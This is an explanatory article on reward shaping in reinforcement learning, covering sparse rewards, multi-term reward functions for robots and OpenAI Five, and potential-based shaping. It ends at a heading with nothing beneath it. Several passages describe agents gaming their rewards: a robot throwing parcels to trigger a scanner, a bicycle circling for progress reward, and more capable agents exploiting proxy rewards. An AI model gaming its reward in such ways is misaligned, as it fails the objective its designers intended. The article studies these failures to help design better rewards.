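# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and why correcting one objective can create new failures

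## What is reward shaping, and what problem does it solve?

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Shaping means adding terms to that function to guide learning towards the behaviour the designer wants. A robot that earns a point only for reaching a charging station might also earn a small fraction of a point for each metre it moves closer. Engineers use shaping to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

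### How a system learns from rewards

At each step, the learner, called the agent, observes a state (for a robot, perhaps its position and camera image), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it usually gives each possible action a probability. The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the user's prompt plus the text generated so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy as the language model itself.

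The agent's aim is a high total over time, not a high reward at the next step. The return from step *t* onwards is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the twentieth action is worth about 0.135 when the agent chooses its first. For language models designers commonly set γ to 1, since every answer ends after a limited number of tokens.

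Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent makes an attempt and receives rewards, and the algorithm uses them to adjust the policy. REINFORCE, one of the simpler algorithms, multiplies its adjustment to each action's probability by the return that followed, so actions followed by a high return become more likely. Other algorithms estimate how much return each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate. Both kinds depend on some attempts scoring differently from others.

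### Why a rare reward teaches slowly

Suppose an agent must make 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and only one sequence is correct. It receives a reward of 1 for getting all 20 right and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, one that comes only rarely. An agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts, and there is a 39% chance that it never succeeds in the first million. Until it succeeds, every return is zero. REINFORCE multiplies each adjustment to the policy by the return, so the policy doesn't change.

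The first difficulty here is exploration, or finding a success at all. The second is credit assignment, or working out which actions earned the reward. Failed attempts make this hard because one with 19 correct choices gets the same 0 as one with none. Successful attempts can make it hard too, as in a slightly more realistic task where only 20 of 200 choices matter. Random success is as rare as before, but when it happens, the algorithm (with γ = 1) strengthens all 200 choices by the same factor, including the 180 that had nothing to do with the result. Those irrelevant adjustments cancel out only over many successes.

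The second difficulty arises constantly in training language models. Yang and colleagues write that the training signal is often a single judgement of a finished answer, or a pass or fail from a set of software tests, with zero reward at every token before the end. An answer can be thousands of tokens long, so that one number is the only feedback on all of them.

Shaping addresses both problems by giving rewards before the task is complete. Suppose a wrong choice ends the attempt in the 20-choice task, and the designer adds a small reward for each correct choice. An agent that repeats rewarded choices and switches unrewarded ones will fail at most 20 times before its first success, and 10 times on average. Real algorithms change their policies in small steps and need far more attempts, but shaping still helps because it turns one problem with million-to-one odds into 20 problems with even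 odds.

The example makes reward shaping look better than it usually is, because it assumes the designer knows all 20 correct choices. A designer who knew them could write them into a program and skip the learning. In practice, the designer has a rough measure of progress, such as the distance to a goal, which can be misleading in a building with dead ends. A shaping term is therefore a guess about the route, and its benefit depends on how good the guess is.

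In *Autonomous Shaping*, Konidaris and Barto (2005) note that delayed reward makes it hard both to find a first solution and to converge on the best one. In their experiment, shaping helped more with the first difficulty than the second. The agent had to slide and rotate a rod through a simulated square full of obstacles until its tip touched a target, with a penalty for each action and a reward at the end. Rather than write a shaping term by hand, they let the agent practise in small worlds and learn to predict reward from the signals of five beacons. It then used those predictions as first estimates for places it had never visited, which has the same effect as a shaping reward. Practice in a single world was enough to produce a statistically significant reduction in the number of steps the agent needed to first reach the target in a much larger test world. The advantage did not last when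 the agent repeated the test world many times. In the test with a beacon on the target, agents with the learned estimates took slightly longer to settle on a final route than one of the unshaped comparison agents and about as long as the other. Konidaris and Barto suspect that the agent had to unlearn estimates that were too optimistic. It would be rash to generalise from such a small and simple world, but it is plausible that the extra signal helped the agent find a first solution and that some of it then hindered further learning.

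### Where the word comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. According to *The World's First Look at Shaping* (Peterson, 2001), Skinner had written about this kind of training for years but had never done it by hand, with a person watching the animal and delivering the food at the right moment. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", which explains how to make a dog hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above that line, and moves to a higher line once the dog clears the first one often.

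*LOOK* magazine challenged Skinner to prove it, and in 1952 printed photographs of a Dalmatian he had trained in twenty minutes to run up a wall. Skinner had taped stripes to the wall to judge the height of each jump. Peterson thinks the dog was probably jumping at the stripes, which would mean that the marks meant for measuring had become its target. This did no harm, because Skinner wanted the dog to run up the wall anyway.

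Roboticists and computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1990s. Gullapalli and Barto published "Shaping as a method for accelerating reinforcement learning" in 1992 (cited in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, 2020). Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot Shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots towards a predetermined behaviour. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, followed laboratory work with animals more closely. Their mobile robot began with built-in behaviours, and well-timed rewards adapted these to several different tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had a simulated agent learn to keep a bicycle upright and steer it to a particular place.

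The meaning of "shaping" changed between animal training and reinforcement learning. Skinner kept raising his standard, so once the dog's head regularly cleared the first line, doing so no longer earned food. Konidaris and Barto observe that researchers have used "shaping" both for a procedure like this, in which a task gets gradually harder, and for extra rewards added to a task that stays the same. The term now usually refers to the extra rewards, and the classical theory assumes that they stay fixed throughout training. An agent with a fixed reward for approaching its goal therefore keeps collecting that reward long after it has learned to approach.

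### Two uses of an added term

In its basic form, reward shaping adds an extra reward to the task reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses *R* for the task reward and *F* for the addition. The agent trains on *R + F*, but the designer judges the result on *R* alone. With several additions, each reward term is multiplied by a number, called its weight, before the terms are summed.

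That description assumes that *R* already captures what the designer wants. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, says there is usually an obvious natural reward for any problem, such as a win in a game or profit in finance. This is true of chess, where the only goal is to win. Finance is a less convincing example, because an investor who wants profit also wants to stay solvent and within the law, and a month's profit doesn't measure either.

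A delivery robot might earn a reward of 1 for each parcel it brings to the right address. Its designer adds 0.01 for each metre of progress towards the address. This addition is a guiding term, meant to speed up the learning of an objective already in the reward function. If it works as intended, the fully trained robot delivers parcels just as it would after much longer training without the term. A guiding term that makes the robot's final behaviour worse has failed. The standard example is Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, which rode in circles to collect its reward for progress. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) later developed potential-based shaping, a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

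Now the designer notices that the reward function has no term for pedestrians, and subtracts 5 for every collision. This penalty is an objective term because it adds something the designer wanted all along but had left out, and it is meant to change the final behaviour. Parcel count alone is not an adequate measure of the result, since a robot that slows down near people may well deliver fewer parcels. A guarantee that the best policy stays the same would not help either, because the best policy under the old reward function hit pedestrians.

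Bahrpeyma's list of what can be wrong with a reward can be divided the same way. The reward may be sparse, delayed, too coarse to show which decisions helped, or an imperfect stand-in for the real objective. In the first three cases, the policy that maximizes the reward is still the right one, and an agent with enough training would eventually find it. In the last case, more training only brings the agent closer to the wrong goal.

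Published work does not always separate shaping that speeds up learning from shaping that changes what the agent should do. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, define shaping as an artificial increment to the task reward meant "to encourage or discourage behaviors", which covers both. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduces shaping as a way to speed up learning, then applies it to ethics, which concerns what the agent should do. The algebra is the same for both uses, and the learning algorithm receives only the total reward, without the reason for any part of it. Some terms also serve both purposes. A penalty on energy use can stop a walking robot from thrashing about early in training and can also reflect the designer's wish for longer battery life.

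### When the reward and the objective differ

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not the reward function expresses it. For the delivery robot, the objective is for people to receive their parcels intact and for nobody to get hurt. The proxy reward is the reward function used in training to stand in for that objective. For example, the robot might earn one point each time a scanner registers a parcel at the right address. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy reward in a way that fails the intended objective, as the robot would if it learned to throw parcels over the garden fence as soon as the scanner registered them.

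Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a courier firm's scanner records may be a reliable guide to its service for years, then become a poor one in the week that a robot starts training on them. Scans correlated with satisfied customers because the couriers were trying to deliver parcels. That correlation need not hold for a learner that tries everything and keeps whatever scores well.

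For many tasks nobody can write down even a proxy by hand, and designers train one instead. A reward model is a model trained on human or machine judgements that supplies the reward in training: after learning from thousands of choices between two answers, for instance, it can score a new answer that no person has read. Yang and colleagues describe the usual recipe. Annotators see two answers and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The common statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B to be

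$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where *s* is the score of each answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of judgements should favour A. The result is still a proxy. A high score means that an answer resembles those the annotators preferred, and whether it is true or useful is a further question.

When a designer finds an agent hacking its reward, the natural response is a correction, meaning a change to the reward function intended to stop that particular failure. Konidaris and Barto warned that added rewards may alter the best solution and lead to unexpected behaviour. For example, suppose that even the delivery robot's most careful trip carries a 3% risk of a collision. With a collision penalty of 5, a trip is worth 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 on average, so the robot goes out. The designer decides that there are still too many collisions and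 raises the penalty to 50. A trip is now worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 on average, while staying in the depot is worth 0, so the best policy is never to leave. The higher penalty has stopped the deliveries as well as the collisions, although the designer did not change the reward for deliveries.

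## Why do designers end up setting so many reward terms by hand?

If a delivery robot has one reward for parcels and one penalty for collisions, its designer has to choose two numbers. Reward functions for real machines usually have more terms. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used a nine-term reward function to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to follow speed and heading commands across slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles. They trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on the real robot.

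### Nine terms for a walking robot

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | Closeness to the commanded speed, from 0 to 1 | +1 |
| Turn tracking | Closeness to the commanded turning rate, from 0 to 1 | +0.5 |
| Vertical speed | Square of the body's up-and-down speed | −4 |
| Tilting | Square of the body's rolling and pitching rate | −0.05 |
| Joint motion | Squared joint speeds and accelerations | −0.001 |
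| Joint torque | Squared motor torques | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | Squared rate of change of the target joint positions | −0.25 |
| Collisions | Contacts by knees or shanks, or by feet against a vertical surface | −0.001 |
| Air time | Seconds each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 | +2 |

Every weight is also multiplied by the length of a time step, which leaves the proportions unchanged. Closeness is exp(−*e*²/0.25), where *e* is the error, so a perfect match scores 1 and an error of 0.5 metres per second scores 0.37. A robot that stands still when the command is 0.75 metres per second scores 0.11.

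Only the first two terms describe the task of following commands. Rudin and colleagues added most of the others to make the motion smoother and more natural, and the air-time term because longer steps look better. These added terms are mostly part of the objective, since the designers want a robot that doesn't bounce or strain its motors, and a robot can do both of those things while perfectly matching its commanded speed.

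The weights are a poor guide to how much each term matters, because they also have to convert units. The largest weight is 200,000 times the smallest, which applies to the squared joint torques. Yet if each of the robot's 12 joints applies a torque of 20 newton-metres, the squares add up to 4,800 and the penalty is about 0.1, a tenth of the reward for perfect speed tracking. At 40 newton-metres, it is nearly 0.4. Falling over has no weight. Instead, the attempt ends when the robot's body touches the ground, and the robot loses whatever reward it would have received in the rest of it. This deters falling only while the expected remaining total is positive. If the penalties outweighed the rewards, the robot would get a higher total by falling early.

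Rudin and colleagues did not remove the terms one at a time, so what each contributes has to be partly inferred. The six penalties alone would favour keeping still, and with only the two tracking terms, a violent walk would score as well as a smooth one at the same speed. They do report that before they tuned the weights, the robot always learned to trot but often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. They got rid of the problem by adjusting the weights, and the final table still has no term for body height.

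They then tried the same reward function on other robots. It worked unchanged on an older ANYmal and on one carrying an arm that added about 20% to its weight. For the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalty and several motor and joint settings. They give no reason for lowering the penalty, and it isn't obvious that they should have, since a lighter robot needs less torque and would have incurred a smaller penalty anyway. Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed a tenth term, a reward for standing on one foot, before it would walk.

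The job has not become much easier since. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, still describe hand-made rewards as slow and brittle, and propose that language models write them instead. In one of their examples, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. It must balance, make contact and push, and they argue that giving any one of these too much weight destabilises the behaviour. A reward mainly for the package's arrival may teach the robot to throw it. The human-designed reward function for this task did not produce the intended push, but the paper gives inconsistent accounts of what happened. In one, the humanoid reaches the package but fails to deliver it, and in another it succeeds by kicking or throwing it.

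### Twenty-one terms for a video game

A walking robot needs many reward terms partly because "walk well" is hard to define, but designers also add terms when the goal is easy to define, such as winning a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five players each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. One game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a reward only for winning would make it very hard to tell which decisions led to the win, which is known as the credit assignment problem. OpenAI Five's designers therefore rewarded or penalised 21 kinds of event.

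Winning gave every hero on the team a reward of 5. Destroying a barracks gave 6, and destroying a defensive tower gave between 2.25 and 4.5. A hero lost 1 for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each experience point. Heroes also gained rewards for health and magical energy, and lost 0.15 for each second spent in the wrong part of the map.

Killing an enemy hero carried a reward of −0.6, even though every player wants to do it, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the reward function already rewarded separately. The negative term brings the total back down. Berner and colleagues did the same for the killing blow on one of the game's minor units. A term of −0.16 left a total of about 0.4, so the gold and experience must have been worth about 0.56. If a designer later cut the gold and experience weights by three quarters, they would contribute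 only about 0.14, and the total would become slightly negative. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the killing blow, even though the term for it had not changed.

The added terms also needed corrections. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so most of the reward arrived late, and training would have neglected the opening. Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by a factor that falls by 40% every ten minutes. Destroying a barracks after half an hour earned about 1.3 instead of 6. They also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, because whatever helps one team hurts the other. Individual rewards made early learning easier, but the aim was for the team to win, so they added a setting that controlled how much teammates shared their rewards.

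OpenAI did surprisingly little tuning of this complex reward function. The team chose it at the start based on members' knowledge of the game, made minor changes when new versions of the game appeared, and found that the first choice worked fairly well. Elsewhere, Berner and colleagues list the reward structure among the things they changed as they learned more, so this account may be slightly simplified. Still, it is some evidence that long reward functions don't always require long searches. It helped that the designers knew the game well and could judge the outcome by who won.

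OpenAI also ran a small experiment that rewarded only the final result. The agent learned far more slowly than with the full reward function, but it reached 155 on the TrueSkill rating. On that scale, random play scores 0, a scripted program that beats beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A gap of ten points means that the stronger side wins at least 85% of games. The agent played the opening less well and learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also lengthened the agent's horizon from three minutes to an hour, presumably so that a distant win would still count.

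Such a rare reward probably worked because the agent played mostly against copies of itself. One side wins however badly both play, so the agent doesn't face the million-to-one odds of a lone learner looking for its first success. Self-play doesn't make credit assignment any easier, which would explain the slow learning.

### A single weight that is hard to set

Even one penalty can be difficult. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button on a box. At each time step the reward function was

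$$r = 0.001\,r_{\text{touch}} + 2.5\,r_{\text{press}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{collision}}$$

The first term grows as any part of the arm gets close to the button, the second measures how far down the button is, and the third grows with the force of any contact with the rest of the box. The touch and collision terms each have a maximum of 1, so one step of the hardest collision cancels 200 steps of resting against the button without pressing it.

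Braun and colleagues note that robots learn unsafe behaviour if the weight on the collision penalty is too low and avoid all contact if it is too high. They tested the second claim by significantly raising the penalty when using Domino, an existing method that trains a set of policies to do a task well in different ways. The resulting policies kept away from the button entirely and earned returns near zero.

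Staying in the depot was the best policy for the delivery robot. The idle arm looks similar, but it would still have earned more reward by pressing the button. Braun and colleagues showed this with their own two-stage method, which first searches over whole movements of the arm and then uses the best ones to help train policies. Under the same raised penalty, the method's return also fell, but it stayed well above Domino's, and every policy pressed the button. Domino's policies had probably incurred the penalty so often while exploring that they stopped approaching the button before discovering how much reward it gave. A designer who saw only the idle arm could not tell whether idleness was the best policy or exploration had failed. Lowering the penalty's weight might fix either problem, though it would make contact rougher, whereas better exploration would help only with the second.

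The ordinary penalty weight of 0.2 could cause the same problem when the exploration method changed. Braun and colleagues also tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters. It bumped into the box so often that the final policies tended to avoid the button.

### Why designers tune one weight at a time

Designers can only find out reliably what a reward weight does by training with it. Trying three values for each of nine weights in every combination takes 19,683 training runs. Rudin and colleagues got a run down to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and at that speed the full search would take about nine months. An earlier system for a similar robot needed 120 hours per run, so the same search would take about 270 years. Trials on a physical robot can also break it. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) gives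 this as a reason to want algorithms that need little tuning. That argument is about the algorithm's settings, but a bad reward weight can also wear out a robot's leg.

Changing one weight at a time takes only 19 runs, but it can miss a good combination. Suppose a robot can stand still, walk with one leg dragging, or trot. In that order, these behaviors score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for speed tracking, 0, 0.3 and 0.8 for effort, and 0, 0 and 0.4 for lifting the feet. The reward is the tracking score, minus a weighted effort penalty, plus a weighted lifting bonus.

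| Effort weight | Lifting weight | Stand | Drag a leg | Trot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | **0.65** | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.65 | **0.70** |

The designer wants a trot and starts from the weights in the first row. The robot still drags its leg if the designer only halves the effort penalty or only adds the lifting bonus, but it trots if the designer does both. Someone who tried each change separately might naturally undo both and look for a third term. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. The best policy depends on the sum of all the reward terms, so changing one weight affects behaviour only if the change is large enough to make a different behaviour score highest.

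### What experts do when they design a reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues watched people design reward functions for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Knox reports in his lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, that trial and error was also used in all eight papers on self-driving cars whose authors described their process to him and his colleagues.

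For the main study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities: 17 doctoral students, one postdoctoral researcher, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. They used the word "expert" slightly loosely, for anyone who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth class on it. Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world, with a cash bonus for the ten best results.

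In this world, food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. The participants had to choose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could simply have given a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from that sparse reward. Nevertheless, 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and on average they tried about four versions.

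Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it did the task as well as the best policy for the sparse reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed, but only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The most common error, which 83% of participants made at some point, was to set rewards by ranking situations from best to worst. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This is a sensible ranking, but the agent collects its reward at every step, so it can keep earning 0.3 a step by standing at the water and drinking. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance of getting there before it is thirsty again. With these rewards,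 the best policy was to drink forever and stay hungry. Only 30% of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time.

The second finding concerns overfitting, which here means fitting a reward function so closely to one learning set-up that it does worse in others. Booth and colleagues could check for this in the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. They retrained agents on every version these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), an abandoned version did clearly better than the final one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm in favour of one that scored 1,031.

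This was one toy problem in a one-hour session, and professionals with weeks to spend would presumably catch some of these errors. But they would also be setting more than four numbers, often without an exact measure of success to check them against.

### Why a good set of weights stops working

Booth and colleagues also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same grid world and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor γ or the learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward function's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under the other.

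Changing the discount factor γ can change which action is best, even when the reward weights stay the same. Knox gives the example of a car that acts ten times a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value. At γ = 0.999, it takes 230 seconds to shrink that far. Suppose a manoeuvre brings a reward of −1 now and 5 about 23 seconds later. At γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth 0.5 now, so the car should skip the manoeuvre, while at γ = 0.999 it is worth about 4, so the car should go ahead.

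Algorithms can also alter rewards before learning from them. Some cut off extreme values to keep training stable, and Knox warns designers to look out for this. In a maze task, Braun and colleagues set the penalty for hitting an obstacle to 100, then limited the reward at each step to between −1 and 2. A collision could therefore lower the reward by at most 3 in any one step. Copying the penalty of 100 into a program without that limit would make it far harsher.

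Changing the simulator can have a similar effect. The arm's collision penalty depends on contact force, and a simulator with stiffer surfaces reports more force for the same touch. Doubling the force from 10 to 20 raises the penalty from about 0.09 to about 0.15 per step. A new task can also break the balance, as the opposite-corner layout did for 11 participants whose reward functions had been fine in the easier layout.

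Designers also have reason to recheck the weights when they switch to a more capable agent. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain level of ability. A reward function may seem safe only because the agent is too weak to exploit it.

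### When shaping was not needed

Knox therefore advises designers to reward outcomes and, in general, not to shape. Outcome rewards are also easier to interpret. If a win earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected return without discounting is the probability of winning, whereas a score of 40 under OpenAI Five's 21 reward terms has no obvious meaning.

The experiments partly support him. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of their participants' reward functions across four algorithms, the plain sparse reward came first for two of them, PPO and A2C. OpenAI's small experiment shows that an agent can learn a very long game from wins and losses alone, if the designer can run the extra games. OpenAI did not take that route with its main system, presumably because the extra games would have lengthened a training run that already took ten months.

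Demonstrations and staged training can do some of the guiding that designers would otherwise do with reward terms. In the second stage of Braun and colleagues' method, half of each batch of training data comes from the best movements found in the first stage. These act much like demonstrations, but no person has to provide them. Because the agent starts with examples of successful button presses, it depends less on the reward function to learn how to make them. Rudin and colleagues used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved on to steeper slopes or higher steps, and one that covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required went back a level. They found it essential to start on easier ground, and with the curriculum, one set of nine reward terms was enough for every type of terrain.

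Designers can replace a reward term that only speeds up learning with a curriculum, a demonstration or more computing power. These can't replace a penalty on torque if the designers want a robot that is gentle on its motors. They have to express that preference in the reward function or in some other way, and decide how much speed they would give up for it.

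## When can a reward term be added without changing the best behaviour?

In their first experiments with a simulated bicycle, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes the bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then back, so the agent was rewarded for about 40 metres of progress per lap without ending up any nearer.

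A soccer-playing robot failed in a similar way. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell discuss both cases and trace such failures to the form of the added reward, which let each agent gain reward overall by leaving a situation and returning to it.

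### A reward for the change in a score

Their remedy starts with a potential function, Φ, which gives every state a number. The designer can choose any numbers, but would normally give higher ones to states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the added reward is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The agent broadly gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving to a lower one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding *F* to a reward function leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, even if the designer's numbers are badly wrong.

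An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor with positions 0 to 3. It moves one position forward or back at each step and earns 3 for reaching position 3, where the attempt ends. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a discounted return of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43. To speed up learning, one designer adds 1 for every step forward and subtracts nothing for steps back. Another uses a potential equal to the position, except at the goal, where it is 0.

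| | Task reward only | +1 for each step forward | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Move from 2 to the goal | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Move from 1 back to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Move from 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| **Return from walking straight to the goal** | 2.43 | 5.14 | 2.43 |
| **Return from shuttling between 0 and 1 for ever** | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

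With the simple bonus, an agent gets a higher return from shuttling than from finishing, even at position 2, one step from the goal. Finishing from there is worth 4, while shuttling between 2 and 1 is worth 4.74. The designer could fix this by raising the goal reward above 3.74, but that threshold depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, it rises to almost 49.

With the potential, the agent still earns 0.9 each time it steps from 0 to 1. It loses 1 on the way back, but this happens one step later, when a reward counts for 0.9 as much, so the two cancel exactly. Bahrpeyma points out that people sometimes wrongly claim that a loop generates no shaping reward at all. Single steps can earn reward even though the whole loop yields no net gain.

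The factor γ in the formula is easy to overlook. The obvious repair for the bicycle is to penalise retreat as much as progress is rewarded, which in the corridor means −1 for each step back. This nearly works, but the agent receives each reward before the matching penalty, and the later penalty is discounted. Moving back and forth between 0 and 1 is therefore still worth 0.53 even though the agent makes no progress, although that is too little to matter in this corridor.

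The soccer robot's reward also has a potential-based version. Suppose Φ is 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, making contact adds 0.9 to the reward and breaking contact adds −1. The robot still gets an immediate reward for reaching the ball, but vibrating against it earns nothing after discounting.

### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along one attempt. If the agent passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the discounted total is

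$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁). Every state in between cancels in the same way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum, and only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term disappears if the attempt ends in a state with potential 0, or if it goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

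The argument applies to bad policies as well as good ones. If a policy falls 0.1 short of the best possible return with shaping, it also falls 0.1 short without it. If a learner can represent only some policies, as with a small neural network, shaping doesn't change which of those policies is best.

The effect on single decisions is just as simple. The value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. Potential-based shaping changes it to

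$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

At position 2 in the corridor, stepping forward was originally worth 3 and stepping back 2.43, since the agent could turn round and finish two steps late. Adding the potential lowers both values by 2, to 1 and 0.43. Every action in a state loses the same amount, so their order can't change. The simple bonus raises the original values to 4 and 4.74, which makes stepping back the higher-valued action.

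### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number, any change that isn't potential-based may make a worse policy the best one "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. This doesn't mean that every other bonus does harm.

If the corridor is one-way, for instance, adding 1 for each step forward is harmless because every attempt collects the same three bonuses. The same bonus fails if the agent can turn round. Its safety depends on which moves are possible and how likely they are to succeed, but a designer can use a potential without knowing either. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the search for the best policy as an optimisation problem and showing that the potential terms drop out. A designer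 using another form of bonus would have to fit it to particular transition probabilities. For designers who do know their task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the reward changes that preserve its best policies.

Hill walking roughly illustrates the difference. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as they have descended, whatever the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops this connection between potential-based shaping and potentials in physics. The connection suggests a quick check of whether a proposed reward term could have a positive discounted total over a loop that returns the agent to the same state.

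A reward term can pass that check and still change the best behaviour. For example, a designer might give a bonus for picking up a key only once per attempt, so that the agent cannot collect it repeatedly. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, and that the rewards language models wrote in their experiments are not guaranteed to avoid this. An agent might fetch a key it doesn't need because the bonus is larger than the penalty for the lost time. Partial credit that a coding agent keeps after failing its task has the same problem.

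Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are not naturally potential-based either. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert them. The agent receives its bonus at each step as usual, and the method subtracts the total at the end of the attempt. In two small simulated worlds, this stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training. However, according to Bahrpeyma, corrections of this sort did no better than exploring without shaping in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that requires a lot of exploration.

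### The final state, changing potentials and several agents

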